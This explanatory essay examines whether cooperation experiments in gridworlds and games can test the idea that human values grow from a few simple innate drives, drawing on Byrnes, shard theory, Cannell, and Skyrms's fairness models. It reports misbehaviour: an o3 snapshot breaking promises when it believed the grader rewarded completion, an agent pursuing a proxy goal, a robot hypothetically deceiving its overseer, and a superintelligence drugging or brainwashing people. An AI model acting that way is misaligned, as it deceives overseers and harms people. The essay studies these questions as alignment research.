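# Whether cooperation in gridworlds and games tests the idea that human values grow from a few simple drives

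## Simple drives, learning agents and the experiments in question

The compact value generator hypothesis is the claim that a short specification of innate drives, given to a capable learner in a suitable world, is enough to produce humanlike values, including care for others. The specification must be short, but the resulting values can be as complex as any adult's.

An innate drive is a reward signal fixed before learning begins, such as pain being bad or food being good when one is hungry. On the view that human values grow from a few simple drives, people are born with only these signals and come to want things like justice or a particular friend's happiness after a powerful learning process has trained on them for years.

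Much of the thinking behind the hypothesis starts from a picture of the brain that Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. He divides the brain into two parts. A "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts life with random settings and learns from experience. A "Steering Subsystem", mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains rules that come from the genome, including the innate drives. Some of these drives contribute to compassion, friendship and spite. Byrnes wants to describe the social drives so exactly that the description reads like computer code. The obstacle is the grounding problem. A fixed rule has to respond to a thought such as "my friend is upset", but the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will encode that thought.

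Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's "shard theory" has a similar starting point. The overview *Shard Theory* begins with a newborn who has hardwired reward circuitry and an untrained cortex, and who at some point gets a lollipop onto his tongue. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives a social example. A friend smiles, the smile triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens whatever thoughts led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. With enough repetition, the person develops a lasting inclination towards friendship. The number of drives, and whether brains work this way at all, remain in dispute.

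The answer matters for people who want to build AI that cares about human beings. If the hypothesis is true, they might need only a short reward function, a good learner and a decent upbringing. Otherwise, they may have to specify caring values in detail or copy them from human examples. Byrnes gives this as a reason for studying social instincts, since someone may one day build a general AI that learns roughly as the brain does. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, sympathetic to Byrnes, cautions that this model of the brain has little to offer AI safety if large language models turn out to be sufficient for general intelligence, and that even a perfect account of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

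Nobody can rerun a childhood with a different brainstem, so the experiments on offer use artificial agents. In some, researchers train small agents from scratch in a toy world and watch whether they share food. In others, researchers take a language model that has already learned from a great mass of human text and train it further on a game until it cooperates. (The aintelope project set out to give simulated agents candidate human instincts as a direct test of the brain theory.)

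### One hungry agent

Both kinds of experiment use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action* and receives a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less than earlier ones.

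*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses a gridworld, a small simulated world made of discrete cells in which agents move and act in turns. This one is a row of five cells with food at the right-hand end, small enough to work through by hand. One agent, the Possessor, can walk along the row. A second agent, the Partner, is trapped at the left-hand end and depends on the Possessor for food.

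The Possessor's state consists of its position, its energy level and whether it is carrying food. The agent can take five actions: LEFT, RIGHT, GET, EAT and PASS. GET works only next to the food, and PASS works only next to the Partner. An action that does not apply wastes a step. The ideal energy level is 0. Energy falls by 0.003 at every step and rises by 0.1 with each meal.

The reward comes from a quantity that Yoshida and Man call the drive, D, which is the square of the energy level. It is 0 when the body is in perfect balance and grows as the body gets further from balance in either direction. The reward at each step is 100 times the fall in D:

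$$r_{t+1} = 100\,(D_t - D_{t+1}), \qquad D = s^2$$

where *s* is the energy level. Suppose the Possessor is hungry, with *s* at −0.3, so that D is 0.09. If it eats, its energy rises to −0.203, D falls to about 0.041, and the reward is about +4.9. If it takes a step to the left instead, its energy slips to −0.303 and the reward is about −0.2. Now suppose it is already slightly overfull, at +0.05. Eating then takes it to +0.147 and earns about −1.9. So "eating is good when you are hungry" fits into one line of arithmetic.

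The policy is a neural network that takes in what the agent can observe and outputs a probability for each of the five actions. Its weights are random at first, so the Possessor moves aimlessly. After each batch of experience, a training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward than expected more likely. In time, such an agent can learn to walk to the right when hungry, pick up food and eat it, even though the reward function has no term for walking.

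This is a small example of the pattern the hypothesis needs, in which a very short rule produces behaviour that nobody wrote down. But such a rule does not by itself produce care for others. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier version of the work, includes a similar setup in which a Possessor whose reward depended only on its own body did not learn to feed its Partner.

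### What the reward measures and what the agent pursues

A trained agent sometimes pursues a goal other than the one its reward function measures. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which it starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin always lay at the far right. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward gave no basis for learning one rather than the other.

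An agent's *learned value* is what it comes to pursue after training. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) offers an explanation of why this can diverge from the reward. In Turner's example, you go out for pizza with friends, and the taste triggers a reward in your brain. That reward strengthens the thoughts that led you there, such as "it'll be fun to see them" and "the shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts were about reward, so you grow to like friends and pizza. Turner concludes that agents trained in this way will mostly not pursue reward for its own sake. The argument is based on how the training works and has no experiment behind it. Turner also set aside the case of a language model that has learned from human text before it receives any rewards.

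In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They made two copies of a snapshot and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader that scores the model rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. They gave each copy a coding job that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Much of the late snapshot's promise-keeping therefore depended on what it believed the grader rewards.

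An agent trained on a reward can end up pursuing what the designer intended, something that merely accompanied the reward, or a favorable judgment from whoever gives the reward. The reward function alone does not determine which. The compact value generator hypothesis relies on this gap between the reward and what the agent comes to value. Someone who loves a friend, for example, wants the friend to be well, and would not accept a pill that produced the same good feeling while the friend suffered. Because of this gap, a researcher who builds a drive into an agent still has to find out what the agent learned from it.

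### Games in which defecting pays

The other setting for these experiments is the social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used the payoffs below in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. The first number in each cell goes to the row player and the second to the column player.

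| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 4 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The row player does better by defecting in either case, and the same is true for the column player. So two players who each look after themselves end up with 1 point apiece, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

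Repeating the game changes the incentives because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. Against an opponent who cooperates at first and then copies your last move, always cooperating earns you 3 points a round, while always defecting earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each round after that. If the game is long enough, even a player who doesn't care about the opponent's score should cooperate.

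The five-cell food world is not a social dilemma in this sense, because the Partner has no moves and so cannot repay a gift or punish a refusal. This makes self-interest easier to rule out as the reason for feeding it than it would be in a repeated game.

An *intrinsic reward* is one that the designer adds to the task's own score or uses in its place. In one set-up, Tennant and colleagues ignored the game's points and penalised the model whenever it defected against an opponent who had cooperated the round before. Any other permitted move earned zero. "Intrinsic" here describes where the reward comes from and leaves open whether the agent values anything for its own sake. An innate drive in an artificial agent is also just a term in the reward function, so an experimenter who wants to model one will usually write an intrinsic reward.

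### Language models start with a past

During pretraining, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a language model is trained on billions or trillions of examples of text or other content and gradually learns the patterns in them. Developers then fine-tune the model on something narrower. They may show it examples of the work they want, or use reinforcement learning to reward the outputs they like. Tennant and colleagues used reinforcement learning on Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model of about two billion parameters that its makers had already tuned to follow instructions. The state was a written description of the game and the last round, and the action was the model's choice between two labels.

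The Possessor starts from random numbers, with no experience of other agents, whereas Gemma2-2b-it has already been trained on a large amount of human writing, including discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Helping and caring

Suppose a woman clears the snow from her elderly neighbour's path every winter morning, either because his daughter pays her or because she worries that he will fall. The two cases look identical, and he gets a clear path in both. The difference shows when circumstances change. If she does it for the money, she stays at home once the daughter stops paying. She also stays at home on a dry day in March when his curtains stay shut until noon, whereas a woman who worried about him would knock on his door.

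Clearing the path is *prosocial behaviour*, action that benefits another agent whatever the motive. *Care* is a learned value that takes another's welfare as an end and still guides action in situations unlike those of training. The hypothesis predicts care, but the experiments mostly count prosocial behaviour, which is passing food in one case and choosing to cooperate in the other. An agent that never helps when help is needed and easy to give is unlikely to care. A high count is much weaker evidence that an agent does care, because the agent may behave differently under other conditions. The late o3 snapshot, for example, kept its promise 91% of the time under one set of beliefs, and anyone who had seen only those runs would have called it honest.

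Small agents trained from scratch have no human text to borrow from, so their behaviour must come from their drives, their learning algorithm and their world. But a world of five cells leaves very little room for anything like the shut curtains in March. Researchers can put a language model into as many unfamiliar situations as they can describe, but if it behaves kindly there, it may have learned that kindness from human writing before the game began. Cooperation in either kind of experiment may also have a simpler explanation. If the designer's reward already includes the other agent's payoff, an agent that helps is doing what it is directly rewarded for, so its cooperation is poor evidence that care can grow out of anything simpler.

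## What the hypothesis claims, part by part

The compact value generator hypothesis contains four claims, and an experiment can support one of them while leaving the rest untouched.

1. *The behaviour claim.* Some short reward function, given to a capable learner in a suitable world, produces prosocial behaviour.
2. *The care claim.* What the learner comes to value includes care, which still guides its actions in situations unlike those of training.
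3. *The content claim.* The learned values are recognisably human in their variety and in the way they conflict, as when loyalty to a friend pulls against honesty.
4. *The origin claim.* Human values do in fact arise this way.

An agent that passes food only because it is rewarded for doing so would support the behaviour claim and none of the others. Another agent might care steadily about its companions but have no other value that a person would recognise, such as curiosity, shame or a sense of fairness. Even if engineers one day built an agent with fully humanlike values from ten lines of code, that would not show that people get theirs the same way. The origin claim is the most ambitious, and someone who only wants to build a caring AI does not need it to be true. Some people do care about others, though, so if their caring grew from a short list of drives, then a short recipe for caring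 exists, at least for a brain and an upbringing like theirs.

Persistence means something different in people than in most artificial agents. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes a desire as a learned concept that seems good in itself because it was active just before a reward. The brain never stops learning, so a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. Researchers usually train an artificial agent, fix its policy and then test it somewhere new. On Byrnes's account, the woman who worries about her elderly neighbour is still learning, and her worry lasts for years partly because her drives keep rewarding it. If a gridworld agent keeps sharing food in a new setting after its learning has stopped, that shows only that the habit carries over.

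### What "compact" measures

A recipe for values can be complex in its drives, its learning algorithm, or the world in which the learner grows up, including the culture. A theorist can simplify any one of these by moving its complexity into another, so calling a recipe "compact" means little without saying what is being counted.

The two sides disagree less about the drives than they seem to. Jacob Cannell, who runs a startup and writes about neuroscience and AI, thinks the drives are simple, while Byrnes thinks they are complicated. But when Byrnes suggested that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), Cannell replied that this sounded reasonable. Byrnes reports the exchange in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, where he guesses that Cannell expects about five separate innate reactions behind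 human social behaviour, while he expects about thirty. In another exchange with Cannell, Byrnes doubted that a single grand theory could cover all the social emotions, but he was very open to the possibility that one, two or three circuits reproduce everything striking about human social life and another 500 add only subtle details. A reward function of thousands of lines would be very short compared with a description of everything an adult cares about, but very long compared with the one-line reward in the five-cell food world.

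However many innate drives there are, each has to be crude. Byrnes and Cannell disagree about whether people are born liking certain landscapes, but they agree that nobody is born liking trees as such. The human genome has only about 25,000 genes, and a tree detector would be too complicated to build from them. The part of the brainstem that handles vision is also small and has low resolution. It may contain an innate "face detector", but this seems to respond to any three dark blobs in a rough triangle. Byrnes thinks some similarly simple function makes certain views pleasant, whereas Cannell thinks curiosity explains the preference well enough. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* leans towards Byrnes's view, arguing that evolution probably gave the brain many highly specific training signals for different parts of the cortex.

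Pope's case for simplicity is mostly about the learning algorithm. He was answering the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had pictured the human brain as an organ for hunting and arguing over meat that Einstein nevertheless used for physics. Pope replied that people are the most general learners known, and that in machine learning, simple designs trained on a large scale repeatedly outperform complicated ones. He also pointed out that GPT-3, an early large language model, was as bad at multiplication as people are, although it wasn't designed for life on the savanna. This is decent evidence that the brain's learning algorithm is simple, but much weaker evidence about the drives, because evolution could have combined a simple learner with many drives, which is roughly what Byrnes believes.

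Pope goes further and proposes a single mechanism behind most human values. The learning part of the brain ends up pursuing things that differ from what the reward circuitry measures, and the resulting motives then bargain with one another. He thinks this bargaining explains why people have so many different values and why they want to keep that variety. If he is right, any learner of this kind would have the conflicts that the content claim requires, with nothing added to produce them.

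Some of the complexity of human values can also come from the environment. A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* observed that one species has produced both the Jains, whose religion forbids harming living things, and the Mongols of Genghis Khan. If their drives were much the same, most of the difference between them came from how they lived and what others taught them. Psychologists have a similar dispute about social norms. The prevailing theory is that people inherit mental mechanisms specialised for rules. Cecilia Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that an account based on cultural evolution fits the evidence better. Her account starts from people's behaviour in complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them.

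In the discussion of the essay *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, one commenter argued that a short reward function doesn't limit the length of the values it trains, because the training data adds information. The same commenter noted that with unlimited computing power you could work out human values from a few bits, since simple physical laws ultimately generated both the data and the reward function. Taken that far, the hypothesis is true of nearly everything and is no use to an engineer. To be useful, it has to include some description of the "suitable world", and somebody has to be able to provide that world.

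The essay itself measures compactness by the number of separate quantities that a person's values depend on. This matters for anyone who hopes to infer values by watching people. The essay uses a bound from Abbeel and Ng on how many demonstrations are enough:

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

Here *k* is the number of quantities, γ sets how far ahead the demonstrator looks, ε is the error you will tolerate and δ is the chance of failure. With a horizon of about 100 steps, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, ten quantities require about 120 million demonstrations and a thousand require about 21 billion. Another commenter supported the idea with findings from language models. Models that learn to write bad code may also start giving false medical advice, and often one or a few directions in the model's internal activity control the whole change. But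 a single direction does not imply a simple concept. A third participant replied that a model may have one direction for "elephant", but you still couldn't explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. Similarly, a person's values might depend on only ten quantities, each of which needs a very long description.

### Empowerment, culture and fragile values

Cannell has a particular generator in mind. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that much of what people value derives from "a few simple universal principles", and above all from empowerment, which roughly means keeping your options open. Its formal definition is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into a later state of the world:

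$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

where *A* is the agent's sequence of actions, *S′* is the later state and *I* is the mutual information between them. In a world without chance, this is just the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Take a bare row of five cells and allow the agent two moves. From the middle it can end up in any of the five cells, which gives log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. From either end it can reach only three, which gives about 1.6 bits. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore move to the middle, and artificial agents with this drive do tend to head for the centres of rooms. Cannell derives the human wish for money, knowledge, status and even fun from the same principle.

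Although Cannell is a leading advocate of simple generators, he also lists exceptions, including care, which he thinks needs its own mechanisms. Empowerment alone would never lead anyone to mate, so he adds sexual attraction, along with mechanisms for empathy, love and altruism that tie people to their families and allies. In his replies to Byrnes, he divides most of the innate complexity in this area about equally between sexual attraction and the instincts that support altruism, and he regards testing such mechanisms in simulated worlds as a large part of the remaining research.

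Byrnes doubts that empowerment explains much about the other drives either. A baby can't work out which actions will give it more options in ten years. A man with a quick temper may gain influence because people avoid crossing him, but that isn't why he loses his temper. Cannell replies that babies first learn to control their own limbs, that the same general learning signal then leads them to try to influence their parents, and that the desire for status comes from this. Byrnes thinks that a desire to be admired is innate. He says he would be far happier to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that some obscure official did, even if the official could do much more for him. That is hard to explain if admiration is only a means to an end, although a habit learned early in life might also outlast its usefulness.

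Drawing on neuroscience and machine learning, Beren Millidge attributes most of the complexity of human values to culture. He argues that values such as justice are mainly concepts that people learn through language, much as they learn the meanings of other words. These concepts come to guide behaviour partly because people imitate what others do and approve of, and partly because the concepts become associated with basic rewards. The basic drives strongly influence behaviour when people are cold or hungry, but much less when they are fed and warm, which leaves a lot of room for learned ideas to guide action. Millidge points out that people often change their values after a conversation or a book, and that they hold values that contradict each other. He describes much of the neuroscience behind his account as speculative.

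If Millidge is right, a short list of drives could be accurate and still explain little about what people value, because values come mainly from culture. A gridworld without language would lack that culture, though a language model would have plenty of it. But earlier people made the culture, and the earliest of them had little to copy, so drives and learning presumably shaped values more over the whole of human history than they do in any one childhood.

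Yudkowsky argues that human value is complex and fragile. *But exactly how complex and fragile*, an essay sceptical of the argument, summarises it roughly as follows. The future people want is hard to describe, and if the description is even slightly wrong, most futures that fit it will be worthless. Complexity is no objection to the hypothesis, which says that a few simple drives produce complex values. Fragility is a more serious problem, because even a short description can be fragile. Changing one character of a ten-line program can make it do something completely different. If small mistakes in a list of drives lead to worthless futures, knowing that a correct list exists is not very reassuring.

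Yudkowsky also argues from evolution that training on a simple target gives no assurance that the learner will adopt it. Natural selection optimised only for passing on genes, and it produced people who mostly pursue other things. Turner objects that human lifetimes are examples too, since each person's reward system trains that person's values, and this has happened billions of times. Most children grow up to care about somebody, which is encouraging. But each child had a human brain and human company, so we can't infer from these cases how much of that care would survive if an engineer got one of the drives slightly wrong.

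### The grounding problem

If innate drives have any part in kindness, they must somehow respond to other people's feelings, which raises the grounding problem. Sugar on the tongue activates a receptor that the genome can build in advance, but there is no receptor for an insult. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes points out that learning alone doesn't explain the connection between an insulting remark and the innate reaction to it. Learning needs a signal that shows when the connection is right, and some part of the brain has to produce that signal.

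Young geese face an easier version of the problem. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, normally its mother, and follows it from then on. Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector fires at anything vaguely mother-like, and that each time it fires, it trains a second detector to recognise whatever the gosling is looking at. When training stops after those few hours, the gosling has a good detector for its own mother, and innate circuitry can use that detector's output. Because the first detector is so crude, a gosling without its mother may follow a boot instead. Cannell calls the general method "correlation-guided proxy matching". A rough innate detector tends to fire at the same time as a more precise learned concept, and this correlation lets older parts of the brain find the concept and connect to it.

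Another person's distress is harder to detect, because it has no reliable shape or colour. Byrnes proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. Suppose you are talking to your friend Zoe and she looks upset.

1. Crude innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking respond to Zoe. They switch on a signal in the Steering Subsystem that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a person".
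2. Over the years, a learned predictor has come to switch on the same signal when you merely think about someone, so Zoe doesn't have to be in the room.
3. The signal draws your attention to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from your own body. The part of your cortex that normally represents how you feel is then free to settle on whatever best fits the rest of your thoughts. Since you are thinking about Zoe, it settles on how she seems to feel.
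4. A second predictor has learned to translate activity in that part of the cortex into signals that the Steering Subsystem can use, such as "distress". It now translates Zoe's apparent feelings in the same way.
5. The Steering Subsystem receives "distress" and "I am thinking of a person" together. The combination means that somebody else is distressed, and a fixed rule can attach a reward or a punishment to it.

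The second predictor must learn only while you are paying attention to your own body. If it kept learning while you watched other people, the repeated mismatch between Zoe's distress and your lack of distress would gradually train the response away.

Byrnes presents the final rule as a circuit diagram, but a simplified version fits on one line:

$$r \propto a \cdot f \cdot p$$

Here *p* is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, *f* runs from positive for a friend to negative for an enemy, and *a* is your level of arousal, which reflects how much the encounter matters to you. Zoe's distress makes *p* negative. If she is a friend, the reward is negative too, and you want her to feel better. If she is an enemy, *f* is also negative, so the reward is positive and you enjoy her distress.

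Nearly all the difficulty is in obtaining *p*. The designer of a gridworld can avoid this difficulty by feeding one agent's energy level directly into another's reward, as in homeostatic coupling. Success in such a world is therefore not evidence that a brain, or an AI that forms its own concepts, could obtain *p* for itself.

Byrnes is sure about the crude detectors and the learned predictors, but he calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative, and as far as he knows nobody has found the neurons that would represent friend and enemy. He cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), who found that rats help other rats through their choice of arm in a T-shaped maze, and Bartal and colleagues (2014), who found that rats release other rats from restraints only if they feel friendly towards them. Byrnes admits that something much simpler could explain these results, such as happy rats squeaking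 in a way that other rats find rewarding.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes sorts the rewards from this circuit into four kinds, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want your friends to be happy | Approval Reward: you want your friends to like and admire you |
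| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want your enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick fights with them |

Approval Reward needs no separate circuit. You react most strongly to another person's feelings at moments such as eye contact, when that person is usually thinking about you. At those moments, the circuit mostly rewards you when that person feels good about you. In time you come to want their good opinion even when they are elsewhere, and to take pride in being someone they would admire.

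The same circuit can also produce different people. Byrnes imagines a woman, Phoebe, who hardly reacts to a stranger's voice in the distance but reacts reliably when someone looks her in the eye. She would grow up with a strong desire for admiration and less compassion. The content claim requires this kind of variety, and the circuit can produce it without extra drives.

Approval Reward differs from the rewards researchers usually give artificial agents. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes asks what would happen if you secretly pressed a reward button whenever you noticed your robot following the rules. He expects the robot would come to want you to notice it following the rules, and would deceive you when that worked better. A person's Approval Reward also responds to thoughts, so just imagining a friend's disappointment hurts.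 The Possessor's reward depends only on its energy level.

Sympathy has some bad effects. If another person's suffering hurts you, you can stop the hurt by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the person is an enemy, or no longer seeing them as a person. Byrnes thinks that sympathy gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, and that they mostly don't want to because Approval Reward gives them a stronger motive not to.

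In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers a superintelligent AI that has Sympathy Reward with nothing to balance it. Such an AI would try to give people more pleasure and less pain, and it would have the power to rearrange the world to do so. It might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or kill everyone and fill the universe with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Either way, nobody would get to live the life they had chosen. He therefore wants to add Approval Reward, which in people leads to honesty, pride in following norms and respect for what others prefer.

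Byrnes isn't sure that this would work. People may behave well partly because somebody might catch them behaving badly, and a superintelligence could make plans that nobody would discover. If it wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into admiring it. On the other hand, some people try to live up to what a cartoon character would think of them, and they can't win the character's approval by brainwashing it. Byrnes concludes that virtue can survive great power but does not do so automatically. The strength of each reward also matters. Very strong sympathy would override everything else and very weak sympathy would have no effect, so there should be a workable range in between, but he doesn't know where it lies.

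Human morality may depend on the hostile rewards too. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, a reader objected that Approval Reward can't explain how people first came to punish those who break norms. Punishing a liar wins you admiration only if people already take it as a sign that you value honesty. Byrnes answered with an example about two sisters. Alice wants pizza and Beth argues for sushi, so Alice gets angry and starts to treat Beth as an enemy. People who see many such quarrels learn that anger at a person is a sign of disliking what that person did. Getting angry at a liar can then impress people who value honesty. This explanation relies on Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, both of which Byrnes would leave out of an AI. The drives behind humanlike values may therefore differ from the drives anyone would want to build into an AI.

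Byrnes supports this account with theory and everyday experience rather than experiments on artificial agents. The account doesn't count against compactness, because two rewards are still a short list and on his account a single circuit produces both. But if he is even roughly right, an experiment with one prosocial term in the reward could succeed completely without establishing the content claim. An agent with only Sympathy Reward might feed a hungry companion and keep doing so in unfamiliar surroundings, which would support the behaviour claim and arguably the care claim. The same agent would drug its companion if the drug produced more pleasure than the food. A kind person lets a friend refuse help, at least some of the time, and an experiment can detect this restraint only if the companion is able to refuse.

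## When a small simulation counts as a test

An experiment tests a hypothesis if its result is much more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a team builds a world that favors cooperation so strongly that its agents will share food with a probability of 0.99 whether or not the compact value generator hypothesis is true. If the agents share, someone who gave the hypothesis an even chance before the experiment should still give it an even chance afterwards.

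The arithmetic comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)+P(E\mid \lnot H)\,P(\lnot H)}$$

Here *H* is the hypothesis, *E* is the result, and *P(E|H)* is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true. In the friendly world, both terms in the denominator are 0.495, so the answer is 0.5. In a harder experiment, the agents might have a 0.5 chance of sharing if the hypothesis is true and a 0.1 chance if it is false. If they share, the probability of the hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83. If they don't, it falls to 0.25/0.70, or about 0.36. Statisticians call the ratio of 0.5 to 0.1 the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability of the hypothesis unchanged, and a ratio of 5 turns even odds into five to one.

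Estimating the 0.1 is the hard part, because a researcher has to think of the other ways the agents could have come to share and judge how likely each one is. For example, if the reward already includes the other agent's payoff, the agents will probably share whether or not human values grow from a few simple drives, and the 0.1 rises to about 0.99.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has a related idea that doesn't need prior probabilities. On her account, a claim passes a severe test only if it fits the result and the procedure would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. How the researchers got their result therefore matters. If a team tries a hundred different lists of drives, each with a 1% chance of producing food-sharing by luck, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. If the team publishes only the list that worked, readers will think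 the result had only a 1% chance of happening by luck. The team can fix this by running that list again in a new world, where it has only a 1% chance of succeeding by luck.

A single working example is enough to prove the behaviour claim, but it may provide almost no evidence that human values really arose this way.

### Possible explanations and actual ones

In philosophy of science, a how-possibly explanation is an account of how something could have come about. In *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (2018), Verreault-Julien contrasts it with a how-actually explanation, which has to identify what really happened.

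A standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, which Sjölin Wirling describes in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* Circles and triangles start out scattered at random over a grid. Each one stays where it is if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to an empty square where that is true. The rule represents people who are content to live in a mixed area, but after a few rounds the grid separates into clusters of circles and clusters of triangles. Schelling's model counts against the idea that segregated cities must be the work of people who want segregation, though it doesn't explain why a particular city, such as Chicago, is segregated.

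One gridworld agent that clearly acquired care from a few simple drives would similarly disprove some people's view that a designer would have to specify caring values in detail. But even a faithful model may not establish a phenomenon's actual cause. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, argues that a toy model can accurately represent both a phenomenon and a proposed cause and still provide only a possible explanation.

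Sjölin Wirling doubts that toy models always show that something is possible. Several philosophers hold that a toy model is evidence of possibility when it is credible in the way a realistic novel is, with all its parts coherent. But Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report* is coherent too, and its plot depends on people who can see the future. Readers reject that as impossible only because of what they already know about the world, and Sjölin Wirling argues that nobody has yet worked out what background knowledge a modeller needs.

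We know what the agents in a gridworld did because a computer ran them. It is less clear what else their behavior shows to be possible, especially if the designer sidestepped the grounding problem by wiring one agent's energy level into another's reward.

It also matters whether anyone understands the result. *How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. If a network learns to share food and nobody can trace why, the result shows only that such learning is possible, and an engineer who wanted to build a larger version would have little idea which features to keep.

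### The precedent of fairness

In the 1990s the philosopher Brian Skyrms used small mathematical models to explain why people think equal division is fair. The debate that followed dealt with many of the issues that gridworld researchers now have to address.

Skyrms's main example was a game in which two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands total no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. In laboratories, most people demand half. Game theory alone can't explain why, because a 90–10 split is just as stable as an equal one. Once the players have settled on either split, neither can gain by changing only their own demand.

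Skyrms imagined a large population in which each individual always makes the same demand, and demands that win more cake become more common over time. If the possible demands are a third, a half and two-thirds, many starting populations end up with everybody demanding half. Others get stuck with an equal mixture of modest players, who demand a third, and greedy ones, who demand two-thirds. Greedy players get cake only when they meet a modest player, which happens half the time, so they average a third of a cake, the same as the modest players. A few newcomers who demand half would also get cake only when they meet a modest player, so they would average a quarter of a cake and die out.

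To get out of this trap, Skyrms assumed that players meet their own kind more often than chance would predict:

$$p(S\mid S)=p(S)+e\,\bigl(1-p(S)\bigr)$$

where *p(S)* is the share of the population that makes demand *S* and *e* is the strength of the correlation. With *e* at 0.2, greedy players keep running into each other, and their numbers fall until five-eighths of the population is modest. The newcomers who demand half now average 0.35 of a cake, against 0.33 for everyone else, and they take over.

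D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, asked why greedy players would seek each other out, since they get nothing when they meet. When they applied the correlation only to players who demand half, who do benefit from it, the trap came back. (In the arithmetic above, the population returns to an equal mixture of modest and greedy players, and the newcomers average only 0.30.) They then let greedy players avoid each other, and the set of starting populations that end in the trap grew by about 67%. When they also reduced players' payoffs for being choosy about partners, it grew by roughly another 13%. The fair outcome had depended heavily on an assumption that Skyrms had done little to justify.

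D'Arms and colleagues proposed three standards for explanations of this kind. The game should be representative, meaning that our ancestors often faced situations like it. The result should be robust, meaning that it survives changes in starting conditions and assumptions. The explanation should be flexible enough to work through several mechanisms, such as genes or learning.

Alexander and Skyrms (1999) answered the objection about robustness in *Bargaining with Neighbors*. They simulated 10,000 players on a square grid, each bargaining over ten dimes with its eight neighbours. After each round, every player copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. This copying made neighbours' strategies correlated, so the model did not have to assume a correlation. From random starting points, equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, compared with about 62% in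 a population of strangers who met at random. On the grid, it took about 16 rounds on average.

They then changed the neighbours and the copying rule separately to see what had made the difference. The figures are the number of runs out of 10,000 that ended in equal division.

| | Copy the most successful | Copy better players in proportion to their success |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed neighbours** | 9,972 | 9,973 |
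| **New random partners each round** | 6,833 | 6,964 |

The outcome depended heavily on the neighbours and hardly at all on the copying rule. The border of a patch of fair players shows why. A fair player one row back from the border collects five dimes from each of eight neighbours, for a total of 40. A greedy player on the border gets nothing from its three fair neighbours and can collect at most 30 from the other five, if they all demand four. Players on the border therefore copy the fair ones, and the patch grows. Alexander (2000) replied to D'Arms and colleagues in *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* with a spatial model that settled on its outcome more reliably than theirs or Skyrms's.

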